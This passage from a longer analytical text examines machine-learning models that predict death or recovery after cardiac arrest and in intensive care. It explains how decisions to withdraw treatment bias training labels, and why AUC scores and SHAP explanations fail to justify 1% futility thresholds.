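Patients in a coma after cardiac arrest have usually gone several minutes without enough oxygen reaching the brain. A ventilator and drugs can keep most of them alive while doctors wait to see whether they wake. Only a minority meet the criteria for brain death, and most deaths come after doctors stop treatment because they expect a poor outcome (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*). *Serum neuron-specific enolase as predictor of outcome in comatose cardiac-arrest survivors*, a study of 97 patients, found that 93% of the deaths were associated with a decision to withdraw treatment.

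Decisions to stop treating patients in a coma after cardiac arrest are mostly judgments of quantitative futility. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, report that most American surrogates choose to stop treatment once doctors believe the patient has no chance of waking, and that doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold. Even undisputed decisions enter the records that would be used to train a model for use in disputed cases.

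### How a decision becomes a label

Suppose 100 patients aged 50 and 100 patients aged 80 are in a coma, and 20 in each group would wake if treatment went on long enough. Their doctors wrongly believe that the older patients are less likely to wake, so they stop treatment for 80 of them and for only 20 of the younger ones. Within each age group, the doctors cannot tell who would have woken. Among the patients still on treatment, 16 of the 80 younger ones and 4 of the 20 older ones wake.

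The hospital's records now show 16 recoveries per 100 patients at age 50 and 4 per 100 at age 80. A developer labels each patient "recovered" or "died" and trains a model on these records. The model gives age a large weight and predicts a 16% chance of recovery at 50 and 4% at 80, although the true chance is 20% at both ages. The difference comes from the doctors' mistaken belief about age, but nothing in the records distinguishes the effect of that belief from a medical effect of age.

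Ordinary testing would not catch this. In records that the developer held back, 16% of the younger patients and 4% of the older ones recover, exactly as predicted, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its AUC is 0.67, but it would have been 0.5, no better than guessing, if treatment had continued for everybody. The whole improvement therefore comes from predicting whose treatment the doctors stopped. The model would also pass external validation at a hospital where doctors make these decisions in the same way.

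Real test results can also hasten the deaths they predict. In the study of 97 patients, doctors decided to stop treatment for 67. Those with a bad result on a test of nerve signals to the brain lived for a median of 4 days, compared with 13 days for those with a better result. The first group probably had worse brain injuries, but a gap like this would also appear if doctors stopped treatment sooner because of the bad result.

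*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a young doctor predicts a poor outcome, stops treatment and sees the patient die, the death appears to confirm the prediction. The paper also cites research suggesting that warning doctors about this bias does little to correct it. A model trained on these doctors' decisions may then be used to advise later doctors.

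### What 38 experts thought of 1,431 deaths

Elmer and colleagues tried to find out how many of these patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 adults in one Pittsburgh hospital's registry who were unresponsive after resuscitation between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome: 246 met the criteria for brain death and 94 left hospital still unresponsive.

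That left 1,431 patients, 60% of the total, whose outcomes the team called uncertain. Doctors had stopped treatment for 867 of them because they expected the brain not to recover. The other 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest. The team also counted these deaths as uncertain because doctors might have withheld treatments such as dialysis without the registry recording it. The paper sometimes describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal, which is too broad.

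The team then recruited 38 specialists from several countries. They met by video in groups of three or four, saw a summary of each case with the original brain scans and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), and questioned someone who had the full record. Each specialist then separately estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing one of seven ranges from "0" to "more than 50%". The reviews took 1,032 hours of the specialists' time and produced 4,381 estimates.

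| Chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | All the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

In 518 cases (36.2%), all the experts put the chance below 1%. In the remaining 686 (47.9%), they disagreed about whether it reached 1%, so whether these patients met a 1% futility threshold depended on which expert was asked.

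A rough calculation can estimate how many of the 1,431 patients would have recovered, which the 63.8% does not measure. It assumes that each patient's chance was at the bottom of its band in the table (1%, 5% or 10%). About 6 patients would have recovered if the most pessimistic expert was right in every case, and about 37 if the most optimistic expert was. Both figures are minimums, since the method counts even a patient with a 60% chance as having 10%. They suggest that most of these patients would have died or stayed unconscious anyway, but that some probably died who could have woken.

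Asking whether *at least one* expert saw a chance also exaggerates the experts' optimism. Suppose three competent experts each have an independent 20% chance of mistakenly putting a hopeless patient above 1%. At least one of them will do so in 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of hopeless cases. Requiring all of them to agree understates their optimism, since one pessimistic expert can override the others. The 63.8% and the 15.9% are therefore best read as two ends of a range of expert opinion.

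No one can check these opinions against outcomes, because the patients died. The experts knew how each patient had died, and they had gained their experience in a field where doctors rarely learn whether stopping treatment was a mistake. Experts from the Pittsburgh hospital gave somewhat lower estimates than the others, possibly because they shared its habits or knew its patients better. The data came from one centre, though Elmer and colleagues say its death rates resemble those in larger studies.

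The team also tested the experts on 30 patients who had recovered, mixing in these cases without telling the experts. The median estimate was "more than 50%", and no expert chose a range below 25–50%. This is reassuring about gross errors, but the case summaries ran up to the day of discharge, when the signs of recovery should have been plain. The test cannot show whether the experts' estimates are calibrated near 1%, which is what matters for futility.

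Elmer and colleagues counted patients as recovered if they left hospital conscious, even if they depended on others for daily care, because most such patients improve over the following months. Many other studies count such dependence as a poor outcome. A surrogate could accept an expert's estimate of a 5% chance of recovery and still decide to stop treatment because the patient would not have wanted to survive in that condition. Elmer and colleagues therefore say that their study does not show that the individual decisions were wrong.

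### Leaving patients out, or counting them less

A developer training a model on this registry must decide how to handle the 1,431 cases. That choice alone can change the overall recovery rate from 26% to 86%.

| Treatment of the uncertain cases | Apparent recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Assume none would have recovered | 620 of 2,391, or 26% |
| Leave them out | 620 of 960, or 65% |
| Assume all would have recovered | 2,051 of 2,391, or 86% |

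Nobody believes the last figure, but the methods that produce the first two are both common. Schoeffer and colleagues say that biomedical researchers very often assume the decisions to stop treatment were right. That assumption lets them keep every patient in the data, but it also led the model in the example to predict 4% for the older patients. It is also an odd assumption for a tool meant to improve those same decisions.

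As with the ambulance crews' records, leaving out the patients whose treatment stopped gives the right recovery rate (here 4 of 20, or 20%) only if those whose treatment continued were typical. Suppose the doctors had instead kept treating 10 of the 20 older patients who would recover, along with 10 who would not. Leaving out the other 80 would then give a recovery rate of 50%, and assuming none of them would have recovered would give 10%. The true rate would still be 20%, but no one could work that out from the records.

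Another idea is a compromise: keep the deaths that followed a decision to stop, but count each as less than a full death. Return to the original 100 older patients, with 4 recoveries among the 20 who continued and 80 deaths after treatment stopped. If each of those 80 deaths gets a weight *w*, the model learns a recovery rate of

4 / (20 + 80*w*)

A weight of 0 is the same as leaving the patients out and gives 20%. A weight of 1 is the same as assuming the doctors were right and gives 4%. A weight of a quarter gives 10%, and a half gives 6.7%. To choose the right weight, the developer would need to know how many of the 80 would have recovered, which would make weighting unnecessary. Down-weighting may be useful for showing how far a prediction depends on the assumption, but it can't produce an estimate to give a family.

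A more principled kind of weighting uses the patients whose treatment continued. If doctors continue treatment for only 1 in 20 patients of a certain kind, the developer counts each of those patients 20 times, so that each also represents the 19 whose treatment stopped. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It fails if doctors stop treatment for every patient of that kind, because there is nobody left to count. It also fails if the decisions depended on things the records leave out, such as what the family said about the patient. Schoeffer and colleagues found both problems in the Pittsburgh data. The first is especially troublesome for predicting futility, because the patients whom doctors never continue to treat are the ones they consider most clearly hopeless.

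### Ten answers to one missing question

The expert opinions offer another way to fill the gap. Schoeffer and colleagues tested how different ways of using them affect a model. They worked with 2,676 patients from the same line of research, of whom 1,026 had known outcomes and 1,650 had died after doctors stopped treatment. They built ten random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees, and varied only how each one handled the 1,650 patients whose treatment was stopped.

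The team calls the underlying problem label indeterminacy. It arises when nobody can know the correct label for some patients, and each way of estimating it rests on an assumption that is arbitrary or impossible to verify. More careful record-keeping would not help, because a hospital cannot find out what would have happened to a dead patient if treatment had continued.

Seven of the ten approaches show the pattern:

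| Approach to patients whose treatment stopped | AUC where the outcome is known | Share of those patients given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but count similar patients more | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use every expert's estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
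| Use only the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Add only cases that all the experts put at 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

The models perform about equally well on the measure in the middle column, which is the one a paper would normally report. But at a 1% threshold, one model would support stopping treatment for about half of these patients and another for fewer than 1 in 100.

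The models' predictions also differed for individual patients. For 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less, which Schoeffer and colleagues call "no chance", while another put it above 10%. One patient's predicted chance was above 70% in the model trained on the most optimistic experts and below 5% in the model that copied outcomes from similar patients, and the reverse was true for another patient.

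Some of the ten approaches are cruder than others, which inflates the 19.6%. Copying the outcome of a single similar patient, for example, is noisy and accounts for many of the largest conflicts. But the two standard approaches also disagree. For 111 patients (6.7%), the model that assumed no one whose treatment was stopped would have recovered gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less, while the model that excluded those whose treatment was stopped gave more than 10%.

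The models disagree about which patients are sicker, so rescaling their predictions would not reconcile them. Schoeffer and colleagues found 74 patients whom one model ranked in the bottom third for recovery and another in the top third. Rescaling would also require known outcomes to rescale against.

Published scores are therefore not very reassuring. Wei and colleagues' meta-analysis of machine learning for cardiac arrest found a pooled AUC of 0.86 for predicting a good neurological outcome. Such an AUC can accurately summarize how well models rank patients by their recorded outcomes. But a surrogate can't learn from it whether "1%" means that patients like this one almost never wake or that doctors almost always stop treatment.

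Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers instead predict something with a knowable answer, such as whether experts have agreed about similar patients. In a dispute, a prediction that specialists would probably disagree is a good reason not to present the case as settled, though any agreement among them would still be a matter of opinion.

### Scoring known and unknown outcomes separately

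Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that researchers should report two scores for a model, because a single score hides what it does with the uncertain patients. They used the same experts' estimates and 2,497 patients from the Pittsburgh registry, 1,068 with known outcomes and 1,429 with uncertain ones. All three studies share an author, Elmer, and analyze the same hospital's patients and the same panel's opinions.

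For patients with known outcomes, Shen and colleagues reported the AUC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of recovery and the outcome, counting recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0, so lower scores are better. If the predicted chance is 80%, the squared gap is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for a patient who recovers and 0.64 for one who doesn't. For the uncertain patients, the team measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the mean of the experts' estimates.

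They then built a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many layered weights) with two settings that control how much it listens to each source. In training, the program tries to make this total as small as possible:

total error = error on known outcomes + λ × (average squared gap from the experts)

With λ at 0, the model ignores the experts, and as λ rises it follows them more closely. The other setting, ω, makes each known poor outcome count ω times as much as a recovery in the first term, which pulls predictions down. The team tried 42 combinations. Three of them show the range:

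| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41.0 percentage points |
| Moderate use of experts (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12.2 points |
| Strong use of experts (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5.3 points |

The AUC hardly changes, as in the earlier study. But the model trained only on known outcomes gives the uncertain patients chances of recovery that differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and are mostly far too high. Bringing it closer to the experts' estimates makes its predictions worse for the patients whose outcomes are known. In that group 68% recovered, so giving everyone a 68% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.218. The moderate model scores slightly worse than that and the strong one much worse,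 though both still rank patients well.

Some of this trade-off would remain even with an ideal model. Imagine 100 new patients who look alike on the first day. If they follow the Pittsburgh pattern, about 43 will have a known outcome, and 29 of those will recover. The other 57 will have an uncertain outcome. Suppose 2 of them would recover with continued treatment. The right first-day prediction for every patient is then 31%, because nobody yet knows which group each will join. Scored afterwards, 31% looks much too low for the known cases and much too high for the uncertain ones. Poor scores on both measures can therefore be partly due to uncertainty on the first day.

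The model's limited information makes this worse. It had only a few facts, such as age, the first heart rhythm, the cause of the arrest and an early examination of movement, and no EEG or brain scan. Doctors who stopped treatment on the third day usually knew more by then, as did the experts.

Most of the experts' estimates were close to zero, so a model can also come close to them by giving nearly everyone a low chance of recovery. A small gap from the experts is therefore limited evidence that a model is good. Shen and colleagues found that the strongly aligned model did roughly this, lowering its predictions even for patients whom all the experts had put above 1%. In a separate comparison of models built from decision trees, assuming that no uncertain patient would have recovered produced predictions that differed from the experts' by 14.0 points on average, compared with 16.4 points when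 the models were trained on the experts' average estimates.

None of these models is precise enough for a 1% threshold. Even the closest was off by 5.3 percentage points on average, so it could not reliably distinguish a patient the experts gave a 0.5% chance from one they gave 5%. Shen and colleagues' work makes developers show which patients they are sacrificing accuracy for, but it does not claim to have found the patients' true chances.

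### Places where doctors rarely stop

Researchers could train models on data from places where doctors seldom stop treatment, because the outcomes recorded there are much closer to what happens when treatment continues. In a Taiwanese registry described in *Identifying Risk Factors for Prolonged Length of Stay in Hospital*, 338 of 571 patients died, and only 4 of those deaths followed a decision to withdraw life support.

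Data from places where law or custom rules out withdrawing treatment are still imperfect. Elmer and colleagues note that doctors there may treat a patient less intensively if they expect the patient to die. If a doctor keeps the ventilator running but doesn't start dialysis, the records won't show a decision to stop treatment. A model trained in Taiwan would also need external validation before anyone relied on it in Pittsburgh, and outcomes would again be missing because doctors in Pittsburgh do withdraw treatment.

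Goetze and colleagues looked for patients whose treatment continued in Germany, where doctors do withdraw it. At eight hospitals, they identified 149 patients who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. They excluded 39 whose treatment stopped within four weeks and lost track of 9, which left 101. A year later, 33 of the 101 had a good outcome, meaning at worst a moderate disability, which is a surprisingly large share for such patients. Even if all 39 excluded patients would have done badly with continued treatment, the share would be 24% (33 of 140).

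The team examined four warning signs: missing pupil and corneal reflexes, a severely abnormal EEG, no response in the cortex when a nerve in the arm was stimulated, and a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein associated with nerve cell injury. None of the 16 patients with at least two of these signs in the second week had a good outcome. Goetze and colleagues add that large Korean and Italian studies, in settings where treatment was rarely or never withdrawn, found no false alarms for any pair of the recommended signs.

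That agreement is the best evidence in this field that some predictions of a poor outcome are not merely self-fulfilling. The German result would be weak by itself, because 16 failures in a row are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 17%, by the formula behind the 1990 rule. The hospitals' doctors also knew the test results and could stop treatment after the fourth week.

Leaving out the 39 patients raises the same objection as before, and Goetze and colleagues tried to answer it by comparing them with the others. The 39 had test results at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment. The brain's response to nerve stimulation was missing in 48% of the 39, compared with 7% of patients with poor outcomes and none of those with good ones. If doctors had been stopping treatment too early in patients who could recover, we would expect at least some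 of the 39 to have test results like those of the patients who did recover.

One or two of the 39 patients might have had a good outcome if treatment had continued. The team's own model could score 30 of them, and gave 27 at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. But it gave a 36-year-old only a 20% chance of one. Goetze and colleagues think severe illness outside the brain explains why treatment was stopped for this patient and for two others whose predictions were less certain. That is plausible, but they did not have the reasons for the individual decisions.

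The German findings do not show that the Pittsburgh decisions were correct. Among the German patients whose treatment was stopped early, the median time from cardiac arrest to death was 11 days. In Pittsburgh, the median time from arrest to the withdrawal of treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis was 76 hours.

### Waiting at least 72 hours

The timing of withdrawal matters because some patients recover slowly. Among the Pittsburgh patients who recovered, half took more than 47 hours to wake and a quarter took more than 91. Yet a quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 37 hours, before most of the patients who recovered had woken.

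The *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025) are meant to prevent such early decisions. According to Resuscitation Council UK, they advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before drawing conclusions, and to first rule out sedatives as the cause of the coma. A poor outcome is then likely if the patient has at least two of six signs: the four that the German team studied (with a lower cut-off for the blood test), prolonged muscle jerking in the first three days, and extensive damage on a brain scan.

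The German data support both the wait and the requirement for two signs. In the first week, 5 of the 29 patients who went on to a good outcome (17%) had neither pupil nor corneal reflexes. By the second week, this sign was wrong for only 1 in 33. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a recent review, lists a false-alarm rate of 0% for the same sign in most studies. The German examiners checked the reflexes by hand, which may explain some of the difference. But if doctors elsewhere stopped treatment when the reflexes were missing, few of their patients would have had the chance to recover and show that the sign was wrong. Relying on two signs also gave a wrong prediction in the first week, for 1 of 15 patients. That patient had no unfavourable signs a week later.

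Delaying the decision to stop treatment is the only remedy that gives developers real outcomes instead of estimates. A patient who wakes on day five might have died if treatment had been stopped on day two, and no one would have known whether recovery was possible. Large trials now also require doctors to wait. The STEPCARE trial plans to enrol 3,500 patients, and Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues (2025) describe its temperature study in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, which describes a related study, says that doctors in the trial should not stop treatment before 72 hours on the basis of a poor neurological prognosis alone.

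But 72 hours is only a minimum. In Pittsburgh, slightly more than half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came later than that, so even with a three-day rule, we would not know how most of those patients would have fared with continued treatment. STEPCARE also has a doctor assess each patient's prognosis without knowing which treatment the patient received. This keeps the comparison between treatments fair, but it does not hide the test results that might lead someone to stop life-sustaining treatment.

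The guidelines also do not provide a prognosis for many patients. In the German study, 53 of the 86 patients with enough tests in the first week had no warning signs, and 29 of those 53 still had a poor outcome. The 2025 guidelines now formally recognise an indeterminate prognosis and call for longer observation in such cases, according to a review of them, *The neurological phoenix*. Doctors and families would most want a model's help with these patients, but a model's 1% estimate is also least likely to be based on observed outcomes in these cases.

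Longer observation has a drawback besides the cost of intensive care, because some patients survive with serious disability. A year after their cardiac arrest, 33 of the 101 German patients had a good outcome and 25 were alive with moderately severe or severe disability. Some of the 25 might have wanted to live in that condition, but others might have refused. Resuscitation Council UK tells doctors to assess neurological prognosis separately from discussing whether to withdraw treatment. It says that discussion should also take account of the patient's age, other illnesses, the condition of their other organs and what they would have wanted.

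## Intensive care: predicting death in ventilated patients

Machine-learning prognosis has the most data to draw on in intensive care, where the 74-year-old man in the opening case has had two weeks of measurements recorded. For patients like him, Prince and colleagues cite a Taiwanese model that they describe as accurate and explainable. Both descriptions are fair by the usual standards of the field, but a model can meet those standards without being able to identify patients whose chance of survival is below 1%.

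### Seven thousand patients in Taichung

Chan, Pai and colleagues (2022) built the model in *Explainable machine learning to predict long-term mortality in critically ill ventilated patients* from the records of 6,994 people on ventilators at one hospital in Taichung between July 2015 and July 2018. They linked these records to Taiwan's national death register, so they also knew who had died after leaving hospital. Within a year, 2,405 of the patients (34.4%) had died.

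The models used 160 facts from each patient's first week in intensive care, including ventilator settings, fluids, vital signs, blood tests and a standard severity score called APACHE II. The team trained three kinds of model on 80% of the patients and tested them on the remaining 20%, about 1,400 people. Logistic regression, the oldest method, gives each fact a weight and adds up the results. The second was a random forest, like the models of coma patients described earlier. The third, XGBoost, uses gradient boosting, which also combines decision trees but builds them in sequence so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

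| Death within | AUC, XGBoost | AUC, random forest | AUC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.858 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 90 days | 0.839 | 0.837 | 0.821 |
| 1 year | 0.816 | 0.809 | 0.795 |

XGBoost scored highest, but only about 0.02 above logistic regression. The scores are typical of the field. Chan and colleagues cite a review of 47 earlier studies, in which those with 1,000 to 10,000 patients had an average AUC of about 0.83.

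They say much less about calibration, which matters more for futility, and describe the agreement between predicted and observed deaths as "fair". The high-risk patient they give as an example had a predicted 71% chance of dying within a year. This patient's treatment would not be futile even by the loose standard from trauma care, which lets doctors stop at a 90% likelihood of death.

Chan and colleagues did not test the model at another hospital, and they call for validation studies at several hospitals. They suggest using the model for triage so that high-risk patients can get more physical, nutritional and psychological support, which is close to the opposite of withholding treatment.

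The model would also be a poor fit for the 74-year-old man. It uses no data from after day seven, and he is on day fourteen with a new organ failure. It predicts outcomes under whatever treatment doctors choose, so it cannot compare his chances with and without dialysis. The first week's data also have gaps. Survivors spent an average of 6.3 days on the ventilator, so many cannot have had ventilator readings for day seven. The team filled gaps with average values and acknowledges that this may have biased the results.

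Taiwanese data do have one advantage. If doctors there stop life support as rarely for other intensive-care patients as they did in the cardiac-arrest registry described earlier, fewer of the recorded deaths will be self-fulfilling prophecies.

### What a SHAP value explains

If the daughter asked how the model arrived at its number, the doctors could show her a chart of SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values. SHAP gives each fact used in a prediction a share of the result, using a method from game theory for dividing a prize fairly among the players who won it.

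Suppose a model uses only two facts, and its average predicted risk of death is 34%. For a patient with low albumin (a protein in the blood) and a high APACHE II score, it predicts 70%. Knowing only the albumin, it would have predicted 46%, and knowing only the APACHE II score, 54%. How much the albumin adds depends on the order in which the model gets the facts. If albumin comes first, it raises the prediction from 34% to 46%, or 12 points. If it comes second, it raises the prediction from 54% to 70%, or 16 points. Its SHAP value is the average, 14 points. The same calculation for APACHE II gives 22 points. Added to the starting point, the two values give back the prediction:

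34 + 14 + 22 = 70

With 160 facts there are far too many orders to try, so software uses shortcuts to calculate the values, which still add up to the model's output.

The Taichung model predicted a higher risk of death when APACHE II was above about 25, haemoglobin was below about 9 grams per decilitre, or albumin was low. These patterns match what doctors already know about very sick patients, which is some reassurance that the model has not made a gross error.

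But SHAP values describe how the model calculates its score, not what is killing the patient. Albumin falls with inflammation, poor nutrition and liver disease. An albumin infusion would raise the measured level and so lower the predicted risk without treating the underlying disease. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are descriptive, not causal.

Some of the model's inputs are doctors' decisions. The explanations for the two example patients include how much fluid one received on day seven and how much feed the other received on day six. Among the 25 most important inputs, those about fluids made up about a fifth of the total importance. If doctors gave less feed to patients they expected to die, a model could learn to treat a small amount of feed as a bad sign. SHAP would then correctly attribute part of the predicted risk to the feed, though the real source was the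 doctors' pessimism.

The same would happen with the 80-year-old coma patients in the earlier example, whose doctors gave up on them too soon. SHAP would correctly show that their age lowered their predicted chance of recovery, and a family would probably find that convincing, even though the prediction would be wrong. Such an explanation can help someone who already suspects a problem to find it, but it can't show whether the model is right.

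### From APACHE to language models

Researchers have used scores to predict deaths in intensive care since the early 1980s. In *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* (2016), Keegan and Soares trace these scores to the high cost of intensive care, the real risk of death, wide differences in practice, and a wish to compare units. The second version of one score, APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), dates from 1985 and gives points for age, chronic illness and twelve measurements such as blood pressure and kidney function. If more of a unit's patients die than their scores predict, its care may be worse than elsewhere.

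Many errors about individual patients cancel out across a whole unit, so they matter less in such comparisons than in decisions about a single patient. *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* warns that even validated scores do not predict individual outcomes accurately enough to determine the level of care by themselves.

Newer models do somewhat better than APACHE. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, trained a neural network on patients in Boston who were still in intensive care after 48 hours. They tested it, without retraining, on 54,696 patients from 205 other American hospitals. Among patients who also had a prediction from APACHE IVa, a later version of the score, the network's AUC was 0.825 and APACHE's was 0.788. The network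 had the advantage of using 48 hours of data, while APACHE used 24. Ordinary gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes Chan and colleagues' XGBoost, also reached 0.825.

Uddin and colleagues also corrected a mistake in an earlier version of their model, which had used each patient's total length of stay in intensive care. Nobody knows that figure until the patient leaves. Removing it lowered the AUC by about 0.02, half the final network's lead over APACHE, so a data leak of this size can easily make a model seem like an advance.

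The results look much less impressive as a basis for withholding treatment. In the Boston tests, 62–67% of the patients in the top tenth of predicted risk died in hospital. In the other hospitals, 48% did, so more than half of the patients with the highest predicted risk left hospital alive.

In the largest recent study, *Identifying subgroups of ICU patients with high mortality rates using machine learning*, van Gemert, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) analysed 807,727 admissions to 84 Dutch hospitals and searched for groups in which at least 80% of patients had died after six months. They found ten, mostly marked by impaired consciousness and low urine output. When they checked the groups in hospitals they had not used for training and in a later year, the death rates were typically within a percentage point or two of the original figures, and only one group fell below 80%. This is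 unusually good evidence that such groups are real. But the study did not look for patients with almost no chance of survival, and up to 20 in 100 patients in these groups were alive after six months.

Another 2026 model is for patients who need both a ventilator and drugs to support their circulation, a group in which disputes about futility are likely. *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* (2026) calls the model investigational because it comes from one centre and has not been externally validated.

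Developers have also begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. *LLM4EHR* (2026) describes a system that uses one to link a patient's measurements over time with the events in the medical record. On two datasets, the system predicted hospital deaths better than the models it was compared with. Chatbots can also make predictions without special training. The review *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* reports that GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.85 for patients in Switzerland after cardiac arrest, compared with 0.83 for existing clinical scores.

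*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to futility because it reports errors separately for patients who died and patients who survived. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the first day's notes on intensive-care patients with kidney failure and asked whether each patient was at high risk of dying in hospital. The model answered "yes" for 93% of those who died, but also for 87% of those who survived.

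The test used equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived, but only 19.3% of the original 4,714 patients had died. With the same error rates, GPT-4o would have flagged about 4,150 of them, and four out of five flagged patients would have lived. This is partly because GPT-4o was asked about high risk, and a patient at high risk can still be more likely to live than to die.

The researchers then used conformal prediction, which predicts death, survival or both for each patient. They tuned it to include the true outcome 90% of the time. It did so for 90.4% of patients overall, but for 99.7% of those who died and only 81.1% of those who survived. It therefore wrongly ruled out survival for nearly one in five survivors. Newer language models may well rank patients better, but a family would need to see the same breakdown for those models.

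### Few patients fall below 1%

*Medical futility and its challenges* (Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri, 2016) defines quantitative futility as a chance of success below 1%. A rough calculation can show how many ventilated patients a calibrated model would put in that range.

Suppose the model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who survived and a higher one for patients who died. The AUC determines how far apart the curves are. Call this distance *d*, measured in standard deviations, and set the centre of the survivors' curve at zero. For a patient with score *x*, Bayes' theorem then gives

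ln(odds of death) = ln(deaths ÷ survivors) + *d* × *x* − *d*²/2

For one-year death in Taichung, the AUC was 0.816, so *d* is 1.27. A chance of survival below 1% means odds of death above 99 to 1, which requires a score of at least 4.75. That is 3.5 standard deviations above the average score even among the patients who died. The table shows how many patients would fall below three thresholds with this model and with a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.90 for the same patients.

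| Predicted chance of survival | Share of patients, AUC 0.816 | Share of patients, AUC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Below 5% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Below 1% | 0.01% | 0.8% |

With an AUC of 0.816, only about 1 patient in 11,500 would have a chance of survival below 1%, so the Taichung study would probably not contain one. The true share could be larger, because real scores don't follow perfect bell curves and most intensive care units have a few patients who are plainly dying. But a model can have an AUC above 0.8 even if predictions below 1% are almost never justified. If such a model makes many of these predictions, it is probably overconfident.

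A model can also have a high AUC even when most of the patients it flags survive. *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* describes a model with an AUC of 0.856 in a test where 7% of patients died. Its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.331. This measure is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over cut-offs, so on average about two-thirds of the flagged patients survived.

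Suppose, generously, that a model gives 1% of ventilated patients a chance of survival below 1%. The Taichung test group of 1,400 people would contain 14 such patients. If all 14 died, the true survival rate for patients like them could still be as high as 19% under the formula behind the 1990 rule.

Settling the matter would require a much larger study. Suppose the true survival rate among these patients is 0.5%, half the 1% threshold. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the threshold, researchers would need about 1,950 such patients, of whom no more than 12 could survive. At a rate of one such patient in every hundred, they would have to test the model on about 195,000 ventilated patients. The Taichung hospital treated about 2,300 a year, so it would need more than 80 years. A national registry like the Dutch one might be large enough, but all the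 patients would also have to receive full treatment, because a death after limited treatment doesn't show that full treatment would have failed.

### Other hospitals, other years

A model can also lose accuracy as treatments and patients change over the years, which statisticians call drift, or when another hospital uses it.

Uddin and colleagues found that their network's performance changed little over time within one hospital. They trained it on patients from 2008 to 2016, and its AUC was 0.878 for other patients from the same period, 0.900 for 2017–2019 and 0.896 for 2020–2022. The last period had a similar AUC even though it overlapped the COVID-19 pandemic and had a higher death rate.

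Performance fell more when the model was applied at other hospitals. In the 115 hospitals with enough patients and deaths for a separate estimate, the middle half of the AUCs ranged from 0.776 to 0.858. The other 90 hospitals had too few patients or deaths to estimate the AUC, let alone the calibration at 1%.

Part of the problem was that hospitals record different things. Boston had a Glasgow Coma Scale score, a standard rating of consciousness, for 99% of patients, while the other hospitals had one for 65%. The network's AUC was 0.852 for patients with a score but 0.775 for those without one, below that of APACHE, which has its own neurological assessment. Missing data can also mean different things in different places. If doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried, having a result at all is a bad sign there, but it is uninformative at a hospital that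 tests everyone.

Calibration suffered too. Uddin and colleagues had trained the network on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivals, so its raw predictions greatly overstated the risk of death. In the other hospitals, they were less accurate by the Brier score than simply giving everyone the average risk. The team corrected this using Boston patients, but the corrected predictions were still too extreme elsewhere. The usual measure of this is the calibration slope, *b* in the equation

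ln(true odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(predicted odds)

The ideal slope is 1, but in the other hospitals it was 0.72. If predictions of 50% were accurate there, which makes *a* zero, a patient with a predicted 1% chance of survival would really have a 3.5% chance. For gradient boosting the slope was 0.84, and the real chance would be 2.1%. These figures are only illustrations, because the slope depends mostly on patients far from the 1% range, but they show how a patient whose predicted chance of survival is at the futility threshold can have a real chance above it when the model is used in another hospital.

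A hospital can recalibrate a model by estimating *a* and *b* from its own patients, and Uddin and colleagues say this would be necessary before any use in a new setting. A few thousand patients may be enough to correct predictions in the middle of the range. Near 1%, the hospital would be extending the fitted line beyond most of its data, and checking the result would take the same very large sample as before.

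### Groups with different death rates

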